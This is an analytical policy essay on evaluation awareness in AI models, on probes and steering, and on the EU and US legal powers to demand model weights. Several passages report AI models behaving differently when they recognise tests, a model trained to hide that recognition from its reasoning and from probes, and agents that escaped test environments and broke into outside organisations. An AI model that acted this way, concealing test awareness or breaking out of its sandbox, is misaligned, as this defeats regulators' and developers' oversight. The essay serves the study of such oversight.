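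Reading and changing internal activity both start from a simple calculation. When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can run it on prompts that say it is talking to an evaluator, then on prompts that say it is talking to a real user, and average the lists for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test":

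d = (average activity on test prompts) − (average activity on real-use prompts)

Imagine that a layer produced only two numbers, which average (5, 1) on test prompts and (1, 1) on real-use prompts. The direction d is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). If a new prompt produces (4, 3), the activity is three-quarters of the way along d from the real-use average to the test average, which suggests that the model has recognised a test. The second number doesn't affect this result. A tester who uses the direction this way has built a probe. The tester can also subtract three-quarters of d, which changes (4, 3) to (1, 3). The first number now matches the real-use average, and the second is unchanged. Researchers call this steering, and they hope that the model then behaves as it would with a real user. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, and the directions are much less tidy.

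Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, showed that steering can work in a case where the model's behaviour in use was already known. They trained a model to write type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data each variable holds, more often in tests than in use. Steering made it write them in tests as it did in use. They calculated the steering direction from the model before this training, so they did not need to know how the habit worked, which a regulator would not know either.

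Anthropic has used the same technique on its own models before release. Its system card for Opus 4.6 covers steered versions of automated audits, tests for deception and flattery, and a biology test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding that suppressing the model's representation of being in a test led to "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for the later Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception and attempts to gain power. The steered Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

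These experiments are the best support for step 4, because access to the internals changed a test's result in a direction that concerns a regulator. But the changes were mostly modest, and they are hard to interpret. In Hua et al.'s experiment, the researchers knew how the model behaved in use and could check that steering reproduced it. Nobody could make that check for Opus 4.6 before its release. Steering can also damage a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering made one model return empty answers at some settings, and that the effects varied considerably between models. A regulator who saw a steered model misbehave would need to show that the same amount of steering in an unrelated direction did not have the same effect. Records of actual use would be better evidence, if they existed.

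### Why the weights contain no line to find

Contag and colleagues could search firmware automatically for Volkswagen's switch because its designers had stored the official test schedules as pairs of curves. An AI model's weights contain nothing comparable to search for, because nobody wrote an instruction that begins "if tested". If a model has learned to recognise tests, that ability is spread across many weights, which may also help it recognise an exam question or a joke.

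Probes might solve this problem, since they read the model's activity and not the weights themselves. To find out whether they work, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model for which they knew, prompt by prompt, whether it had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign, first when the instructions only identified the model as one of the fictional family, and then when they also stated that it was in an evaluation.

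| Prompts | Not told | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks using tools | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| WildChat, real users' conversations | 14.8 | 62.1 |

The model marked nearly all exam questions as tests, but few of the harmful requests that make up many safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues then used ten probes and two other methods to try to predict, from the model's internal activity beforehand, whether the mark would appear. None did so reliably, and overall they did not consistently beat chance. The researchers considered this an easy case because the cues were conspicuous.

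The result has two weaknesses. The sign seldom appeared on AgentHarm even when the instructions said that the task was an evaluation, so it does not perfectly track what the model recognised, and some apparent failures of the probes may be failures of the sign. The reading methods were also all built on the original model, not the trained one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about figures such as Anthropic's 43 percent, since Anthropic's examiners also relied on readings of internal activity. Steering is less exposed to this problem, because a tester who suppresses the recognition throughout a test does not need to know which prompts triggered it. At present, a regulator would learn more by experimenting on a model's internals than by inspecting them.

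### A trigger that nobody wrote

Volkswagen's engineers installed the switch on purpose and later improved it, whereas AI models' ability to recognise tests seems to arise largely as a by-product of training. In o3 it grew during training in other skills. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, parts of Anthropic's training had "accidentally encouraged" earlier models to reason about tests. Anthropic removed those parts before training Opus 4.5, but the new model still mentioned tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic is therefore in a very different position from Volkswagen, because it tried to remove the behaviour and failed.

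Volkswagen knew that its cars recognised emissions tests, and the agencies had to get that information out of the company. An AI developer may not know how often its model recognises tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A government team given the weights would start with the same uncertainty and know less about how the company trained the model.

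An independent team might find things that the developer missed or had little reason to look for. It could, for example, measure the effect of evaluation awareness, a measurement that cheema found missing from the Mythos 5.2 card. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop testing once they get a reassuring result. These are good reasons to let outsiders test a model's internals, but they rest on the value of a second opinion, not on any resemblance to the Volkswagen case.

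A developer could also cheat by deliberately training a model to behave well on regulators' tests. The evidence would be in the training data, the instructions to staff and the company's emails, much as the label "homologation" in Bosch's documents revealed the purpose of Fiat Chrysler's timer. The weights would be a poor place to look for proof. Donnelly and colleagues used only ordinary training methods to hide the signs of recognition in their model, and its weights contain no label identifying that training. A regulator who suspects fraud should ask for the training records before the weights.

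Intent may not matter much in the rule itself. A car's software can be an illegal defeat device even if nobody meant to cheat. An AI regulator could likewise limit how much worse a model may behave in use than in its tests, whatever the cause. To enforce that limit, the regulator would have to measure behaviour in both settings, which it could do without access to the weights.

### Whether the weights have to leave the building

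Even if step 4 is right, and experiments on a model's internals reveal something that no outside test can, step 5 doesn't follow. To steer a model, a tester has to run it, record its activity and change that activity as it runs. The de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe allows all of this, and fine-tuning too, on the developer's computers. Outsiders usually lack even this access to closed models. Li and colleagues consider methods that examine the internals an important complement to their own questions, but note that outside researchers can't use them on closed frontier models. The evidence on evaluation awareness therefore supports demanding much deeper access than most testers get today, but not a copy of the weights.

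With a copy of the weights, a regulator would not have to trust that the interface leads to the model on sale, but testers can also check this by sending the same prompts to the interface and the public product and comparing the answers. The comparison needs some care, because a product is more than its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products have the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A government with a copy of those weights would have the core of both products but could not tell from the weights what Fable refuses to do.

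Tests are harder to keep secret when they run on the developer's own computers. If the company can see the prompts, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which would then recognise the tests more easily. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models that learn about tests in training may behave more safely when tested, even if their reasoning never mentions a test. The EPA responded to Volkswagen's cheating by keeping its screening tests secret, and an AI regulator has the same reason for secrecy. It might forbid the developer to record the testers' work, but it would have trouble verifying compliance. Running the tests on a copy of the model on a government computer with no network connection would solve the problem, but it would also create a second place from which somebody could steal the model.

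A regulator can run most secret tests without the weights, by using ordinary paid accounts, where its prompts are hard to distinguish from those of other customers. The case for a copy of the weights is strongest when the regulator needs to experiment on the model's internals and has particular reason to distrust the developer, for instance because the model's behaviour in use contradicts its test results and the company's explanations keep failing. CARB and the EPA were in roughly that position with Volkswagen in the summer of 2015, and they got the real explanation by withholding certificates, without asking for the code.

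## On what terms could a government demand model weights?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to the weights of the most capable AI models, but accounts published up to early December mention no case of it doing so. No US agency has a power written for that purpose. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force a frontier model off the market within hours, but its officials have examined such models only with the developers' agreement.

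### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties fall on suppliers of models with "systemic risk", a class that includes the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's AI Act site, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* pages give the current text of three powers that are used in sequence.

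1. Article 91 covers documents. The Commission can request the paperwork that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. Article 92 covers the model. The AI Office can run its own evaluation, after consulting a board of member states, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which another program sends queries to the model.
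3. Article 101 covers refusal. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 92 does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation adopted on 20 July, does. Under it, a decision demanding access may cover the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The decision may demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the evaluation, and it can make the developer switch off logs that would record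 the evaluators' work. Switching off the logs would help keep test questions out of the company's next training run. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a copy of the text kept by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the model", and the weights are most of the model, so a developer would have a weak objection that the Commission has added weights to a law that does not name them. The Commission's power to take a copy away is more doubtful. The regulation lists access to weights without saying where they must be, and the power to set speed and capacity makes most sense if the model stays on the developer's computers.

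National authorities face a stricter rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted tests and audits based on the maker's data and documents or found them insufficient. The Commission must meet a similar condition when it evaluates a frontier model for compliance, but not when it investigates a systemic risk. The law therefore protects a recruitment program's code more firmly than a frontier model's weights. This difference is defensible because the documents may not mention a systemic risk, but it leaves much to the Commission's judgment.

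A July 2026 amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left these provisions unchanged. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so national authorities have little reason to ask for code yet. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, as the European Commission's *Article 75* page shows. If a French firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a national authority remains responsible. If that authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must share what the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

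### How far the Commission has gone

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies to offer it access to their models. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model built for cybersecurity. Anthropic had met Commission officials four or five times about its Mythos model but had not given them access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, its spokesman gave no specifics.

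The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

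The EU AI Office sent information requests to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed over whether the EU AI Act covered the incidents, probably because most of its duties concern models on the European market and these agents were being tested. But some duties start earlier. For example, a company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

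In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Risto Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. If the Commission finds the new answers insufficient too, it will have met the condition for an evaluation under Article 92.

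### What American officials can demand

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the United States has come to a federal reporting system. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the research institute LawAI, explains that the order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their safety tests, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them. The government would have learned where the weights were without receiving them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

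Biden's order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. The section also covers inspection of a company's records, premises and property, so a future president could try to use it to examine weights on site. LawAI notes that officials have mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries, and that critics questioned its use even for regular reports. Congress would also have to keep the law in force, because its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

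Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can check them for dangerous cyberattack capabilities. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "access" means sending queries or something deeper.

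Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks export-control law was probably the basis and says the government had never before used that law to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

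The dispute was about how easily users could get past Fable's safeguards. Officials believed a tester had found a way to make the model help with a serious cyberattack, while Anthropic said the tester had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Both sides could have settled the question by testing the product. The weights would have been little help, because Fable's extra safeguards are separate from the model it shares with Mythos.

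A Senate bill would go much further. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers would have to supply material on request, including code, training data and weights, and could not deploy a system if they did not comply. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2026, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

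| Measure | Position at the end of 2026 | What the government can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | In force and in use | Documents and answers |
| AI Act, Article 92, with the July 2026 regulation | In force, no reported use | Anything from queries to weights |
| AI Act, Article 74(13) | In force, but the related duties start later | Source code of high-risk systems, as a last resort |
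| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked | Reports on training, tests and the security of weights |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Early access of an unpublished kind |
| US export controls | Imposed on two models, then lifted | Nothing, but they can stop access |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, not passed | Weights, code and training data |

### Whether Regulation AT argues for case-by-case demands

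Developers who oppose a standing government power to demand weights can cite the CFTC's plan to obtain trading code without letting the owners object first. The industry resisted, and the plan failed. These developers can argue that a government should have to justify each demand for weights to a court, as it does with a contested subpoena.

The history only partly supports the argument. Industry opposition persuaded the CFTC to give up open-ended inspection in 2016, but the commissioners still approved the revised proposal over the industry's objections. The agency withdrew the plan only after the election gave Republicans a majority. The new majority drew its reasons from the industry's objections, but a Democratic majority might well have adopted some form of the rule.

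The version that the CFTC withdrew was also case by case, because the commissioners had to approve each demand. Critics objected that the owner had no chance to contest a demand before complying. The European Commission's power over weights works in nearly the same way. Officials must adopt a reasoned decision for each model, and a company that refuses has to argue its case while facing a fine. It can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, but it doesn't have to.

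Standing access does not always provoke strong opposition, as the FDA's factory inspections show, but device makers get permission to sell in return. AI developers in the United States are in the same position as the trading firms because they need no permission to sell.

A chance to object matters more to an AI developer than to a trading firm. The firm loses little if CFTC staff ask for too much code but keep it secret, whereas no court can undo the harm if an agency takes a copy of a model without good reason and loses it. The developer therefore needs a hearing on where the weights will be kept and who will guard them more than one on whether the agency may examine the model at all.

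A subpoena is too slow when a developer is about to release a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so if it had contested a subpoena for Fable 5 for five months, the court would have ruled after both replacements were out. The agency would also have needed to know about the model in advance. Developers in Europe have to tell the Commission, but the United States government depends on the voluntary framework.

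The delay matters less after an accident if the evidence survives. The Managed Funds Association proposed to the CFTC a duty to preserve code, combined with access by subpoena, and the same arrangement would suit weights well. A developer would keep the weights, settings and logs of every version that it released or used widely inside the company. Storage is cheap compared with training, and the duty would not require a copy to be kept anywhere new.

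If a government wants to examine a model before release, a legislature could shorten the process without removing the hearing. The June 2026 order allows the government up to 30 days. A law might give the company five of those days to file an objection with a specialist judge and the judge another five to decide, while government testers began with ordinary queries. The law would also have to let the agency delay the release until the judge had ruled, or the company could avoid handing over the weights by waiting out the 30 days.

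### Whether documents can replace the weights

The FDA can leave a device's code with the maker because it can refuse to let the maker sell the device. A government that could block the sale of AI models in the same way might never have to ask for their weights.

No such approval exists for AI models in Europe or the United States. The closest EU equivalent is an interim measure that lets the Commission order a company to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the evidence must at first sight show a breach of the Act. The Commission has to establish these grounds, whereas an FDA reviewer who is not convinced can withhold approval.

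The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration has created an approval system in all but name. Its best evidence is the June 2026 release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited that release at the government's request, two weeks after Anthropic's models had gone offline, and made the model widely available only after officials agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request bad news. HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, also doubts that the framework is voluntary when the government can impose export controls afterward.

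Such pressure delays a release, but it does not produce the evidence that makes the FDA's system work. A pump maker can read which documents the agency wants, while a developer facing an unpublished framework has to guess what would satisfy officials. The public can't tell whether officials approved a model because of its test results or because they were on good terms with the company. The think tank fears favouritism but reports no proven case, and secrecy would make one hard to detect.

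The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that weights fit export law fairly easily because they are a technology that someone can send abroad. But using a model over the internet leaves the weights on the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend these controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

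The methods for proving that a frontier model is safe are much less mature than those for an infusion pump. Engineers know what an overdose is and can show that a pump won't deliver one. There is no agreed test for whether a model would help a user make a weapon, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. Alex Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that developers should make a "safety case" before they begin development, much like the ones the FDA recommended for infusion pumps. But the FDA's reviewers could compare each argument with thousands of reports from pumps in use.

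Access to the weights would not fix this immaturity. The methods for reading a model's internals are even less mature, and the probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried could not reliably detect when their model had recognised a test. A regulator that cannot judge a developer's test results is unlikely to do better with the weights. It needs some way to check the developer's documents. The open letter to EU leaders notes that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and it asks for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

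Much of that checking needs only queries. Suppose a developer reports the results of 200 safety tests. The regulator could pick 20 at random and have its own staff repeat them on the same version with the same settings. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the 200 results, the sample would have a nearly 90 percent chance of including at least one false result. The staff would still miss dangers that no test covered, and deeper access could help find those.

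Mark and Scher say a proper approval system in the United States would need an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies claim powers of great economic importance from vague laws. They also doubt that ordinary rule-making can keep up with the technology. New legislation became more likely when Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, but Trump can veto it.

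### Weights as property

A copied set of weights is a working product, so a rival with the computers to run it could offer much the same service the next day without paying for the training. A trading firm can make stolen code worthless by changing its strategy, but an AI developer can only respond to stolen weights by building a better model.

The law also protects weights less than it protects code. Copyright covers code, so a programmer can sue someone who copies it even after it becomes public. Musser explains that weights come from training, a mathematical process, and so lack the human authorship that copyright requires, and that patents rarely fit them either. That leaves trade-secret law, so the developer depends entirely on secrecy. Secrecy is already imperfect protection, because a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate the original's answers, though only approximately.

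A leak of weights can also hurt people who have no stake in the company. Whoever stole the weights that Fable and Mythos share would get the model without Fable's safeguards, and could retrain it to refuse even less. The copy would lose commercial value each time a better model came out, but would lose its usefulness to an attacker much more slowly. Giancarlo asked whether the CFTC could be trusted with other people's property, but an agency that held weights would also have to protect the public from leaks caused by its own mistakes.

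The size of the models offers some protection because it makes stolen weights harder to run. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive like those that went missing from the bank regulator. But the H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them, and serving many users or running thousands of tests takes far more. A lone thief could rent that much equipment only with some difficulty and risk, but a large company or a hostile government would already have it.

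The regulator faces the same limit. An agency with its own copy of the weights needs its own secure computers, or it has to rent them from a cloud company, and the largest cloud companies sell AI models themselves. On this point, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sensibly relies on the Department of Energy, which already runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and guards nuclear weapons secrets.

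### Whether a demand for weights would take property

Under the *Monsanto* test, the strength of a takings claim depends heavily on what officials do with the weights. If they examined a model at the developer's offices and kept its secrets, the developer would still have exclusive use of the model. Its claim would then be about as weak as a trading firm's claim over code that the CFTC had read.

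A confidential copy that the agency uses only for tests is a closer case, but the result is probably the same. The company bears more risk, which might lower its value, but nobody else gains the use of the model. If hackers stole the copy, the company might have no claim, as with source code, even though its loss could exceed the agency's whole budget.

The answer changes if officials use the model for their own work. A government has no use for a trading firm's program, but it has many uses for a frontier model, and agencies pay for access. HSF Kramer describes an administration that wants AI for "all lawful government purposes" and has fought Anthropic over the limits in its contracts. If an agency demanded weights for a safety review and then used them for its own work, it would avoid both paying for access and the contract limits. That would be much closer to the EPA's use of Monsanto's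 data for the benefit of competitors, and a law that allowed safety reviews should expressly forbid such use.

A company's expectations depend on what the law says before it hands anything over, so a US law could set out its terms in advance, as the pesticide law did from 1978. But without an approval system, the law would offer companies nothing in return, and Musser notes that some scholars think a government can't make companies give up property rights even as a condition of a licence. The cautious course is for the government to promise confidentiality and keep that promise.

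Musser also suggests a procedure for compensation, like the arbitration in the pesticide law. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure. An arbitrator would struggle to price a frontier model, but having a procedure would make a court less likely to block the examination. Courts have excused governments from paying for property taken in an emergency, so a developer could not count on compensation if its model were causing serious harm at the time.

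Free speech law gives developers little extra protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that programmers write but not weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read, which it treated as expression, from code that only machines read. The decision does not bind other courts. In any case, a demand to show weights to an official in confidence does not restrict anyone's speech.

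### Examination on the developer's premises

Most of the objections weaken if the weights stay on the developer's systems. The first proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

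The idea resembles US supervision of nuclear power. Since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at working power plants, where they can enter the control room and read the records every day. The plant's licence obliges the operator to admit them. The AI evaluators, by contrast, would be third parties with only the access that the company chose to give them, and either company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

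Even so, an embedded evaluator could see things that someone visiting for a week would miss. The Hugging Face attack began in a test inside OpenAI, so no inspection timed for a product's release would have prevented it. Someone who worked there every day could have followed the logs as the agents communicated, or asked the engineers why the test environment had a way out. The Commission had to rely on what the companies chose to write down afterwards, and judged it insufficient.

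Keeping evaluators independent is harder than giving them access. Developers already influence outside work on their models, and evaluators on long placements would also make friends at the company and perhaps hope for a job there. Under the Commission's July regulation, officials choosing an independent expert must consider any contract the candidate has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, so experience as an embedded evaluator would count against a candidate. A company can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it doesn't choose the expert.

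A government could close part of the gap by legally requiring embedded evaluators to report serious findings to a regulator and protecting them from dismissal when they do. It would also have to decide who pays them. If the companies paid into a common fund managed by the regulator, no evaluator would depend on the company under examination for their pay.

A cryptographic fingerprint would help examiners on the developer's premises confirm that the model they test is the one on sale. A standard program computes the fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the whole file of weights, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string. The developer would register each version's fingerprint with the regulator, which could not reconstruct the model from it. Examiners would recompute the fingerprint on the computers that serve customers and on the one reserved for their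 tests. Because a company could still route some customers to another version, examiners would have to choose for themselves which computers to check, at random and without notice.

American export controls could conflict with a European regulator's demand to examine weights. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the control list before Trump withdrew the rule, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could bar Anthropic's own foreign researchers from them. If the government restored the rule, a developer might need an American licence to show its weights to a European examiner in San Francisco, and might face a European fine if it refused to show them. A similar conflict could have arisen in June 2026, when Anthropic was under orders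 for 18 days to keep every foreign national away from its two newest models, but the Commission's power to demand access did not begin until seven weeks after the order arrived.
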